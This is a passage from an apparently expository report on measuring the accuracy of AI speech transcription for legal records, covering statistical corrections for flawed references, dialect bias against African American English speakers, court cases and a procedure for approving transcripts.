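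This procedure can never raise the AI's WER, because each decision either confirms an error or removes one, and nobody checks the 9,000 words on which the AI and the reference agree. In the example, it would have moved the second AI system's score further from the truth.

Makers of medical tests often used the same procedure, called discrepant resolution. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote for companies that submit tests to it, recommends against the procedure because two tests that agree may both be wrong. According to the FDA, resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect referee.

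It accepts checking either a random sample of all cases or every disagreement plus a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the listener also hears a tenth of the passages on which the AI and the reference agree, and finds 36 shared errors. That implies about 360 shared errors in all the agreed passages, so the AI made about 600 + 360 = 960 errors, a WER of 9.6%. Adding the 36 without multiplying by ten would give a WER of 6.4%, which is far too low.

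If an AI transcript differs from the reference in only a few places, it makes sense to check every disagreement, because the listener then spends their time where most of the errors are. But the listener shouldn't know which passages are disagreements. When there are several AI systems, each disagrees with the reference in different places, so a simple random sample is usually easier.

### How many speakers to check

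As with an uncorrected gap, the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of speakers in the sample, not the number of words. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated comparisons of two AI systems on 3,000 sentences. The sentences came in blocks of 30 with related errors, as they would if each block came from one speaker. Confidence intervals calculated at the 95% level as if every sentence were independent contained the true difference only 78% of the time when errors within a block were weakly related, and 41% when they were strongly related. Intervals calculated from whole blocks contained it about 95% of the time, as they should. On two sets of real recordings, the block-based intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those that treated sentences as independent.

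These intervals come from the bootstrap, which also works for the corrected gap. A program draws speakers at random from each group until it has as many as the group originally had, and it can draw the same person more than once. It should draw checked and unchecked speakers separately to keep the number of checked ones constant. It then calculates the corrected gap for these speakers and repeats the process 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021) resamples speakers within each group in this way for uncorrected WERs.

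For planning, the formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues give is quicker. For one group it is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(s² / n + t² / N)

where s is the standard deviation of the speakers' corrections, n the number of checked speakers, t the standard deviation of their ordinary WERs, and N the number of speakers in the full set. For the gap, the evaluator adds both groups' terms under the root. The formula treats the checked speakers as separate from the full set, so it is only approximate when they are part of it.

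Suppose each group has 200 speakers, and the ordinary WERs have a standard deviation of 7 points for AAE speakers and 2 for mainstream speakers. The corrections have standard deviations of 4 and 1, respectively. For comparison, the last column of the table uses only the trusted WERs of the checked speakers, which have standard deviations of 6 and 2.

| Checked speakers per group | Margin for the corrected gap | Margin with trusted scores alone |
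|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±2.7 points | ±3.9 points |
| 20 | ±2.1 points | ±2.8 points |
| 40 | ±1.6 points | ±2.0 points |

With 40 checked speakers per group, the 95% interval for the 3-point gap in the first example is 1.4 to 4.6 points. With 10, it is 0.3 to 5.7, and should be a little wider because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for so few speakers. About one point of the margin comes from the choice of the 200 speakers, and checking more of them won't remove it.

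A small gap can easily go undetected. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, σ is the standard deviation between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how sure the evaluator wants to be. For a 10-point gap, a standard deviation of 15 points and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. That figure is for a test that looks for a gap in either direction, whereas the one-sided test they describe needs about 28. The same reasoning applied to the figures behind the table gives about 20 checked speakers per group for a 3-point gap, or 35 with trusted scores alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for such calculations and warns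 that treating the cheap measure as the trusted one leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

Herron and colleagues also point out that collecting more words per speaker helps only up to a limit, because it makes each speaker's score more reliable but doesn't reduce the differences between speakers. An evaluator with a budget for four hours of trusted transcripts should therefore take six minutes from each of 40 people rather than an hour from each of four.

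The groups don't need samples of equal size. Mozer recommends a rule, published by Jerzy Neyman in 1934, that assigns more checks to the group whose errors vary more. In the example, the corrections vary four times as much among AAE speakers, so 32 of the 40 checked speakers should come from that group. The margin is then ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.1 for 20 speakers from each group. The evaluator can estimate the variation from a pilot with a few speakers from each group.

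Herron and colleagues suggest leaving out speakers with extreme WERs, since the cause may be peculiar to those individuals. This is risky here because the speakers with the highest WERs may be those who use the most AAE, and removing them would hide the problem the evaluator is looking for. It is better to have a trusted transcript made for each of them, outside the random sample, to see whether the errors are in the AI transcript or the ordinary reference. If the evaluator still wants to exclude someone, the report should give the results with and without that speaker.

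### Errors in the trusted reference

The corrected WER estimates what the AI would score if the whole test set had a trusted reference, so errors in that reference can bias the estimate. Suppose the trusted transcribers and the AI make the same mistake on 2% of AAE speakers' words, and the trusted reference is otherwise right. The corrected WER for these speakers is then 2 points too low, and checking more recordings with the same transcribers won't reveal the error.

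The trusted transcribers should therefore take the same known-script test as everyone else. If they get 1% of AAE speakers' words wrong and 0.5% of mainstream speakers', these errors can shift the gap by at most 1.5 points. A corrected gap of 3 points is larger than that, but with 40 checked speakers per group, the lower end of its interval is 1.4, just below 1.5. The evaluator could say that the AI very probably does worse with AAE speakers, but couldn't quite rule out the opposite.

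For some recordings, nobody can make a trusted reference. Artificial Analysis dropped a set of meeting recordings from its benchmark because correcting the transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. If the trusted transcribers often can't settle what a group of speakers said, a corrected WER for that group would look more certain than it is.

The correction also doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups. In Fair-speech, a collection of commands that 593 people spoke to a smart speaker, men had a far higher WER than women. When Herron and colleagues compared men and women of the same ethnicity, age, first language and social background, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Black speakers still had a higher WER in similarly matched comparisons. A trusted reference would not have exposed the misleading result for men, since the transcripts weren't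 the cause. An evaluator could apply the regression from *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) to the checked sample. It adjusts for other known factors and allows for differences between individual speakers.

### When no recording survives

When the official and AI transcripts still exist but the audio doesn't, nobody can make a trusted reference, so the evaluator can't calculate a correction. A sensitivity analysis can still show how wrong the official transcript would have to be to overturn the finding.

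Fogliato and colleagues faced the same problem with their reoffending scores, since nobody can check arrest records against all the offences people committed. The researchers treat the records for black defendants as complete and ask how many white defendants would have had to reoffend without being caught to change a given conclusion. (They make this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and show how to drop it.)

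If 4% of all white defendants had reoffended undetected, equal COMPAS scores might no longer correspond to equal rates of reoffending in both groups, depending on the scores of those 4%. At 7%, equal scores probably wouldn't correspond to equal rates, whatever the undetected reoffenders' scores were.

Unseen offences could also explain an apparent difference between groups. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. But if 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had escaped arrest, the scores would be accurate for both groups. A small difference in the chance of arrest could therefore explain the whole finding. If many more had escaped arrest, the score might even underestimate the risk for white offenders.

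In other cases, the true disparity could be larger than it looks. If 12% of the white defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended without being caught, Black and white defendants would have reoffended at the same rate. Under most assumptions about who those people were, the differences in the score's error rates between the two groups would have grown.

For transcripts, the question is how many errors the AAE speakers' reference would have to contain for the measured gap to disappear. Take the full-set WERs from the first example, 14% and 6%. Suppose that 2% of the mainstream speakers' reference is wrong and the AI repeats none of those errors, so its true WER for them is 4%. The gap disappears if the true WER for AAE speakers is also 4%. How bad their reference must be for that depends on how many of its errors the AI repeats word for word:

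| Share of the reference's errors that the AI repeats | Reference error rate at which the gap disappears |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One in ten | 12.5% |
| One in five | 16.7% |
| One in four or more | No rate is high enough |

The last row follows from a contradiction. If the AI repeated a quarter of the reference's errors, the reference would have to be wrong on 20% of words. The AI would then share errors on 5% of words, but its true WER is supposed to be 4%.

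The evaluator next has to judge whether such error rates are plausible. The Philadelphia court reporters' 17% error rate applies only to sentences chosen for their AAE grammar. If similar reporters had a 2% error rate on all other sentences, sentences with this grammar would have to make up more than half of the testimony for the overall rate to reach 10%. That is unlikely for most witnesses, so the gap would probably remain, though it might be much smaller. If the original transcribers are still available, testing them with a known script would give a better estimate.

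The analysis should also cover cases where the measured WER is the same for both groups. Suppose it is 6% for each, and the reference for mainstream speakers has no errors. If 10% of the reference for AAE speakers is wrong and the AI repeats three-quarters of those errors, its true WER is 6% − 10% + 2 × 7.5% = 11% for AAE speakers and 6% for mainstream speakers. An AI trained on transcripts by the same reporters might well share that many errors, so equal WERs that haven't been checked against the audio are poor evidence that the AI treats both groups equally.

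In such cases the evaluator should follow the FDA's advice and report how often the two transcripts agree, without calling it accuracy. The agency also warns against using statistical models to estimate the true accuracy without a trusted reference, because different models can fit the same data equally well and produce very different estimates. It recommends reporting results for a range of assumptions, as in the table.

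## Deciding whether an AI transcript can serve as a legal record

A court may have to accept or reject an AI transcript before anyone has measured the AI's errors on the speakers in the case. Even an average error rate would only partly help the court decide, because a case can depend on one sentence. Lawyers also copy sentences from one document into the next, so a single mistake can do harm long after the hearing.

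### How a wrong word travels

Suppose a witness says in a deposition, "My cousin been called the police", but the transcript has "My cousin Ben called the police". At trial, she testifies that her cousin Keisha made the call. The opposing lawyer reads out the deposition and asks whether it was Ben or Keisha. The jurors now have a reason to distrust her, even though her account hasn't changed.

The trial transcript will correctly show "Ben" in the lawyer's question, because the lawyer did say "Ben". Anyone who compares the transcript with a recording of the trial will find no mistake, and would need the recording of the deposition to discover the error.

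If the losing side appeals, the appeal judges normally read the transcript instead of hearing the witnesses again, and they presume that the trial court was right. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) explains that in California the side that appeals has to demonstrate the error from the record and loses the point if the record is inadequate. An appellant whose argument depends on a mistranscribed answer therefore has to get the transcript corrected first.

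### Mishearing and misreading

Rachel Jeantel was on the phone with Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, shortly before George Zimmerman shot him in Florida in 2012. When she was asked before the trial about a voice she had heard over the phone, the transcript recorded her answer as "I couldn't know Trayvon". In a 2016 article in the journal *Language*, the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King reported hearing "I could, an' it was Trayvon" on the recording. A lawyer could use the transcript's version to challenge her if she later testified that she had recognised his voice. But the jury that acquitted Zimmerman heard Jeantel in person, and one juror said afterwards that she was hard to understand and not credible. We therefore can't tell whether the transcript made any difference.

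The man whose "groun" was transcribed as "gun" was speaking Jamaican Creole, in a British case. Jamaican Creole differs from AAE in grammar and sounds, so a transcriber who had passed a test in AAE might have made the same mistake. Another transcriber wrote "fitna be admitted" as "fit to be admitted". "Fitna" is a variant of "finna", so the speaker meant that somebody was about to be admitted, not that they deserved to be.

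In other cases, a judge misinterpreted words that had been transcribed correctly. The dispute about "he finna shoot me" comes from *United States v. Arnold*, in which the judges had a recording of a woman's emergency call. The majority quoted her as saying "he's fixing to shoot me" and upheld the conviction. The dissenting judge transcribed her words more exactly, with "finna", but misunderstood the grammar and considered the tense guesswork.

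The "lawyer dog" ruling is another misreading. In 2017, the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Warren Demesme, who had told the police, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog", often spelled "dawg", is a way of addressing somebody, like "man", and a comma after "lawyer" would have made that clear. One judge, Scott Crichton, wrote separately that the "reference to a 'lawyer dog'" was too ambiguous to count as asking for a lawyer, but the rest of the court did not adopt his reasoning. Some lawyers think a better reason to call the request ambiguous is that it began with a condition, "if y'all think I did it".

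| What the person said | What the transcriber or judge made of it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| I could, an' it was Trayvon | I couldn't know Trayvon | Mishearing |
| Mi drap a groun ("I dropped to the ground") | I drop the gun | Mishearing |
| Fitna be admitted | Fit to be admitted | Mishearing |
| He finna shoot me | Present or past, nobody can tell | Misreading |
| Give me a lawyer, dog | A reference to a "lawyer dog" | Misreading |

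Better transcription would prevent only the first three. In the other two, an AI with a WER of zero would have given the judges the same words to misread. To deal with misreading, a court can ask a linguist or another qualified person who knows the dialect to explain the sentence, and keep that explanation separate from the transcript.

### An AI error about a lawyer

*AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) describes a similar mistake by an AI in *U.S. v. Smith*, a federal case in Michigan. Prosecutors supplied an AI transcript of the defendant's post-arrest interview. It quoted him as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here", while agents kept questioning him. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that he had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

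The AI got seven of the eight words right, for a WER of 12.5%. But the wrong word could affect whether the interview can be used as evidence. Under US law, the police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, but asking whether you need a lawyer usually doesn't count as a request for one.

The mistake favoured the defendant, and the judge caught it because the recording still existed and he chose to play it. No court reporter had checked the transcript, which the court had received only to help it follow the audio. If the AI had turned a request into a question, the judge might have had less reason to listen. The defence would then have had to notice the error, but a suspect's lawyer wasn't in the room and may know what was said only from the transcript.

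### Depositions in Texas

In December 2026, the Texas Supreme Court decided whether a lawyer may use a deposition transcript that was not prepared by a certified court reporter. Patrick Hughey had sued the construction company Reddico for wrongful termination. His lawyer recorded a company representative's deposition on Zoom and had it transcribed by Skribe, which uses speech-to-text software assisted by a human transcriptionist. The witness read the transcript, made some corrections and certified it as accurate. Reddico objected that state law required a certified reporter, and the trial court struck the transcript and barred Hughey from taking further depositions this way.

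The Supreme Court overturned that order. Chief Justice Blacklock (2026) wrote for the court in *In re Patrick Hughey* that when a deposition isn't taken down in shorthand, the parties may produce a transcript by any reliable means. The other side can ask the judge to have a certified reporter transcribe the deposition again, but it has to show that the method or the transcript is unreliable, and the use of software alone doesn't show that.

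The court expressly did not decide whether Skribe's method is reliable. Reddico had never questioned the transcript's accuracy, so the judges had no alleged errors to consider. The decision is therefore not an endorsement of AI transcription.

Blacklock mentions other safeguards, including severe sanctions for lawyers who intentionally or recklessly use a materially wrong transcript. These sanctions should deter fraud and gross carelessness, but a lawyer who honestly believes "Ben" is correct is neither dishonest nor obviously reckless. The objection procedure also works only if somebody notices a problem. A party who can't afford to have the recording checked, or whose lawyer doesn't know the dialect, is less likely to meet the burden of proof. Certified reporters' transcripts have the same problem, since a certificate doesn't establish skill with AAE.

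The witness's own review was a better safeguard, because she knew what she had meant. But witnesses may tidy up their grammar, and few remember a long deposition word for word, so a reviewing witness should have the recording as well as the transcript.

### Hearings without any record in California

The alternative to an AI transcript is sometimes no transcript. According to a state commission's report that Guerrero quotes, California's civil, family and probate courts (probate covers matters such as wills and guardianships) held over a million hearings and trials in the year to March 2024 without providing a way to make an official transcript. The commission estimated that litigants had no access to an official transcript in over 70% of civil, family and probate proceedings. The Los Angeles court counted more than 332,000 hearings without a word-for-word record in 2023.

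Rich litigants could hire their own reporters, and a 2018 ruling entitled poor litigants to a free one if they asked, but courts often had none to send. Poor litigants then had to wait, sometimes for months, or go ahead without a record. A San Diego legal aid lawyer said more than half of her organisation's clients in that position went ahead without one. The Family Violence Appellate Project said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors who wanted help with appeals because no record of their hearings existed, even when their accounts suggested they had a good case.

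A state law restricted audio recording in most of these proceedings. In August 2026, the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled that courts must still provide a way to get an official record to anyone who asks for one and can't afford a private reporter. If no reporter is available, the court has to record the hearing. *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings* (Dangelantonio, 2026) reported that by November, people in certain Los Angeles cases could request the official audio.

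The reporters' associations and a union objected that the courts' management and funding choices had partly caused the shortage, and that new licensing rules and remote reporting would increase supply. Several reporters and a lawyer said that recordings were unreliable because microphones missed some speakers, significant portions were unintelligible, and the staff who were supposed to watch the equipment had other work. The people bringing the case replied that it didn't matter which method was better, because their clients weren't being offered a choice between them.

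That reply justifies making a recording, but not treating any transcript of it as accurate, and the ruling is about recording, not AI. *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (At the Lectern, 2026) points out that a poor litigant with a recording still doesn't have a transcript. AI is an obvious way to produce one cheaply.

In appeals under Rule 8.868 of the California Rules of Court (2026), a properly prepared and certified transcript of an official recording is "prima facie" true and complete, which means that a court accepts it unless someone shows otherwise. If a court used AI to draft the transcript and the person certifying it missed an error, the error would also be presumed correct.

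### Pilots in Britain and Ireland

In England and Wales, contractors transcribe Crown Court proceedings, and a victim of crime may have to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for a transcript, according to the Law Gazette. In April 2026, the government announced a study of whether its AI system, Justice Transcribe, could replace this service. The Ministry of Justice says the study will explore how the system could meet the required accuracy standards while reducing time and cost.

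Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, told the New Law Journal that she expected the research to cover how accuracy can be "verified and guaranteed". If the researchers compare Justice Transcribe with the contractors' transcripts, their reference will be faulty. For each dialect or accent common in the court, they should compare both with a trusted reference.

Other courts already use the system for something less demanding. *Our Work*, by the Justice AI Unit, describes pilots in which live AI transcription replaces the notes that judges and lawyers take by hand. Handwritten notes leave out a great deal, so an imperfect transcript could easily be more complete. *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026) reports that a Crown Court judge let six barristers record proceedings instead of taking notes, which the court called a leap into "uncharted territory".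 A transcript that is good enough to replace notes can still be too inaccurate for an official record, and the danger is that people will start quoting it as if it were one.

Probation officers use Justice Transcribe to transcribe meetings. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, published a case study of the tool, *Productivity improvement* (2026). According to Scottish Legal News (2026), the office estimated that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. Harrington and colleagues point out that the ministry regularly reports the number of meetings and the estimated time saved, but not accuracy. The time saved is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy, because an officer can save a lot of time by not checking the transcript.

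Errors from such meetings can reach a court indirectly. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, September 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of these tools was harming the integrity of written documents and posed significant risks for family justice. A judge who reads a social worker's report may not know that a quotation in it came from an AI transcript. Social workers should therefore check such quotations against the audio and identify them in their reports as AI-transcribed.

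Ireland's Courts Service chose a narrower use for AI, making recordings searchable so that judges and staff can find an exchange without replaying a five-hour sitting. The system is not meant to replace the external transcription service, and users are told to check its output against the audio before relying on it. The developers tested it on recordings from courthouses across the country because they worried about accents and local expressions, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026).

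The Courts Service reported a word error rate of 2.2%, with 585 errors in more than 30,000 manually checked words. Those counts give a rate just under 2%, so the reported percentage must use a different word count or contain a mistake. The difference hardly matters if the transcript is only used for searching. How the checkers worked matters more, because if they read the AI's transcript while they listened, they probably missed some of its more convincing errors. The Courts Service says that poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents, but a single overall rate can't show whether that was true of every accent.

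In the United States, the National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, has also studied AI transcription and identified both benefits and risks. The technology could make transcripts easier to get and courts more accessible, according to the Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026).

### Who said it

WER usually ignores who spoke each word. Suppose an officer asks two people in a car whether the gun is theirs, and the passenger says "yeah". If the transcript gets every word right but assigns the answer to the driver, the WER is zero even though the confession is attributed to the wrong person.

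*AI vs. human transcription*, in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, compared AI transcripts of police body-camera recordings with human-edited ones. The recordings were 176 videos of 73 incidents, about 23 hours long in total, from a large US police department. The researchers used several measures of how similar the texts were and whether they assigned speech to the same people. The AI captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially in complicated encounters with several people. The researchers consider AI suitable for searching large collections, but not for replacing human transcription where it matters who said something.

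The finding about speakers is probably more reliable than the one about words. The term "human-edited" suggests that the editors may have started from AI drafts, in which case they could have left in some of the AI's misheard words. The study also doesn't compare dialects, so a police department can't use it to determine whether the AI transcribes AAE speakers' words less accurately, or whether it confuses two AAE speakers with each other more often than it confuses two mainstream speakers.

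An evaluator should count words attributed to the wrong speaker separately, because word error rate (WER) ignores them. Suppose an AI transcribes 1,000 words without adding or skipping any, but gets 30 wrong and attributes another 80 correct words to the wrong person. Its WER is 3%, but 11% of the words are either wrong or attributed to the wrong speaker. The evaluator should also count how many answers are attributed to the wrong person, because a short answer such as "yeah" or "no" can be decisive.

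A separate microphone for each person makes it easier to tell who is talking in a courtroom or a video deposition. This rarely works on a street, where one camera records everyone. Harrington and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting their recordings down to one speaker at a time, so their error rate of about 10% doesn't include mistakes about who was talking.

### Comparing AI with a reporter, or with nothing

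If a court would otherwise have no record, an AI transcript is usually an improvement, provided the court keeps the recording. A litigant can then find the disputed ruling, play it and ask for a correction. The court can also have a person or a better AI transcribe the audio again. Without the recording, the case for AI is weaker. The two sides can sometimes write an agreed account of a hearing that nobody recorded, and a fluent but wrong transcript could discourage them from trying or give one side a reason to refuse.

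The choice is harder if a court reporter is available, because a reporter can see who is speaking, ask a witness to repeat an answer and stop two lawyers from talking at once. Software that transcribes a recording the next day can't do any of this. A repeated answer also makes the recording clearer, which helps anyone who later checks the transcript.

But reporters ask only about problems they notice, and court reporters in Philadelphia got about one word in six wrong in sentences with AAE grammar. A shorthand record without backup audio also preserves only what the reporter thought the witness said. If the reporter typed "Ben", a linguist who reads the notes ten years later can't hear how the witness stressed the word, as they could with a recording.

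These arguments don't establish that an AI would do better than the reporters. The Philadelphia researchers didn't run any AI on their 83 sentences, and Walker found that human and AI services both did worse with Black English. An evaluator has to test the reporter and the AI on the same speech. If they make different mistakes, courts might do well to keep a reporter in the room, record everything, and use AI afterwards to find passages worth checking. This would cost more than AI alone and wouldn't help courts that can't find reporters.

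A cheaper arrangement is to have a clerk monitor the recording, with permission to interrupt. The clerk could listen through headphones and ask a witness to speak up when the microphone fails. This would answer one of the California reporters' objections, but only if the clerk has no other duties during testimony. A clerk who doesn't know AAE still won't know to ask what a witness means by "been."

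### Whether human review is enough

Organisations that adopt AI transcription usually promise that a person will check the result. Reviewers catch many errors, particularly nonsense, because it prompts them to play the recording.

The trouble is with errors that look and sound plausible, of which Harrington and colleagues found about three per minute in their recordings. At that rate, an hour of speech would contain about 190. If a reviewer caught 60% of them, more than 70 would remain. A better system might make a tenth as many, but even then there would be seven or eight left in an hour. (The 60% is invented, and may be too optimistic for errors that sound right, since the draft primes the reviewer to hear its words.)

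In many systems the AI also writes a summary, and Harrington and colleagues note that the person responsible may check only the summary and never see the transcript. A summary could turn "do I need a lawyer" into "the suspect discussed legal representation", and a reviewer could not tell from it that the suspect had asked a question. Reviewers may also become less careful if most of the transcripts they see are good.

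A better check uses people who haven't read the AI's version. A court can ask tested listeners to independently transcribe the disputed passages and a random sample of the rest. Having them transcribe everything would cancel the savings from using AI.

Checking the sample measures how accurate the transcript is but corrects few of its errors. Suppose an hour of testimony is divided into 360 ten-second passages, ten of which contain a serious error. If listeners check 36 passages at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the errors, but on average they will find only one of the ten. A bad result should therefore lead to a full transcription of that witness's testimony, rather than just a corrected sentence.

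An organisation that plans to have clerks correct the AI's drafts should measure the errors that remain after clerks have corrected them under the usual time pressure. The AI's raw error rate would overstate the errors in the final record, and the error rate after three linguists had spent a week on the draft would understate them.

### A procedure for deciding

A court, police department or law firm can use the following procedure. AAE is again the example, but the steps apply to any dialect that is common among the speakers.

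1. **Define the use.** Write down who will use the transcript, what they may do with it, and what they would have without it. "Helping staff find passages in a recording" is a use. "Supporting the justice process" is too vague to test. Say what is forbidden too, such as quoting the transcript in a court filing without listening.

2. **List the errors that can't be tolerated.** For evidence, the list should include wrong speakers, added or missing negatives, changed names, questions turned into statements, and changes in when something happened. It should also include missing speech, because a transcript with an answer left out can read perfectly well. Ask lawyers and people who know the dialect to add examples from real cases.

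3. **Set the limits before the test.** Decide how many serious errors per hour would be acceptable in each group's speech, and how large a difference between groups. Otherwise people who have already bought the system will be tempted to approve whatever it scores.

4. **Test the AI and the human alternative on the same recordings.** Score both against a trusted reference, and report the results for each dialect. Use recordings from the actual courtrooms or cameras. Harrington and colleagues stress that an evaluation applies only to the system and kind of data it covered, and recommend involving the people who will use the transcripts. Include the normal human review in both results.

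5. **Keep the audio.** Store the original recording for at least as long as someone can appeal or reopen the case, with a separate track for each microphone if possible. Link each passage of the transcript to its place in the recording. Check before the hearing that the equipment works, and during it that it's still recording.

6. **Provide independent listening.** If anyone disputes a passage, have two people who have passed a test in the dialect transcribe it separately, without seeing the AI's version or either side's. If they can't agree, mark it as unclear. A judge may still have to decide what the witness said, but should know that the listeners were unsure.

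7. **Make correction easy.** Tell witnesses and parties how to request a correction, and give them free access to the recording. Don't require them to prove an error before letting them listen. Keep the old wording visible in a log, and tell everyone who received the transcript about the change, because they may have quoted it elsewhere.

8. **Approve a particular version for a particular use.** Repeat the test when the supplier changes the AI, when the court changes its microphones, or when the transcript acquires a new use. Stop relying on it for a group of speakers if the random checks exceed the limit.

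A small test can't prove that serious errors are very rare. If an evaluator finds none in T hours of one group's speech, and such errors occur independently at a constant rate, the upper end of the 95% confidence range is about

3 / T errors per hour

To show that the AI makes fewer than one serious error per ten hours, the evaluator therefore needs at least 30 hours of that group's speech without a serious error. Transcribing each hour of recording takes four to ten hours, so even with only one trusted transcriber, the work would take 120 to 300 hours for each group. Errors also cluster by speaker, so the real requirement is higher. Most courts won't do this, so they need the recording and a way to correct the transcript even if the AI does well in the test.

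### Applying the procedure to searching

Suppose a public defender's office wants to find every mention of a particular street in 2,000 hours of recorded interviews, and nobody will quote the AI transcripts without listening to the audio. An incorrect tense or a missing "um" hardly matters for this search, but a missed street name does, and so does a wrong timestamp, because it sends the user to the wrong part of the recording.

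The evaluator should measure how many of the relevant passages a search finds, known as recall, rather than WER:

recall = relevant passages found / all relevant passages

A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee good recall. Harrington and colleagues report that CrisperWhisper got about 90% of the British recordings right, but recognised "Bradford" only 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. A search for "Bradford" would have missed a quarter of the mentions. They also noticed several errors in the software's word timings.

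To measure recall, tested listeners go through a random sample of recordings and mark every passage on a few chosen topics, without using the transcripts. The evaluator then searches for those topics. Here is an invented result:

| | AAE speakers | Mainstream speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Found by searching the exact words | 150 | 184 |
| Found after adding likely misspellings and mishearings | 180 | 190 |
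| Still missed | 10% | 5% |

The office could reasonably accept the system, because without it the staff would have time to listen to only a small part of the collection. But they should know that a search misses twice as many passages from AAE speakers, and that somebody may have said a phrase even if the search doesn't find it. If a client insists that a witness mentioned the street, somebody should listen to the whole interview.

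The same transcript would be unacceptable as a list of everything the prosecution must hand over to the defence. A missed passage might support an alibi, and the defence may never learn of it. For that use, the office would need to search in several ways and have people listen to the recordings most likely to matter.

### Applying the procedure to an appeal record

Suppose a family court wants to use AI transcripts for appeals. The users are now the appeal judges, who will rely on exact words and probably won't listen to the whole hearing. The court sets a limit of one serious error per hour for either group, after review. It then tests four arrangements on the same hearings, with these invented results:

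| Serious errors remaining per hour | AAE testimony | Mainstream testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporter | 6 | 1 |
| AI alone | 9 | 3 |
| AI, with a clerk correcting the draft | 5 | 1 |
| AI and clerk, but AAE testimony transcribed from scratch by tested transcribers | 1 | 1 |

The AI with a clerk does slightly better than the court reporter, so replacing the reporter wouldn't make the record worse. But AAE speakers would still have five times as many serious errors, well above the limit. Only the last arrangement passes. The court shouldn't decide which testimony gets this treatment based on a witness's race. It could ask witnesses or their lawyers whether they want a transcriber who knows a particular dialect, and have a tested listener sample the hearings for dialect that nobody mentioned.

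If the court can't afford to have every hearing transcribed from scratch, it can do this only when someone appeals. Most hearings never lead to an appeal, so there would be far fewer hours to transcribe. Until then, the court can give the parties the AI transcript, with a label on every page stating that it is a draft and that the recording prevails if the two differ. The recording should go to the appeal court along with the final transcript.

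The court also needs a rule for lost or unusable audio. Without a recording, nobody can check a disputed answer, so the AI transcript shouldn't be presumed true and complete. The judge could treat it as one piece of evidence about what was said, along with the judge's and lawyers' notes and the witness's account. The judge could also let the sides agree on a statement of the testimony. If they can't agree on an answer that might decide the appeal, the judge may have to hear the witness again.
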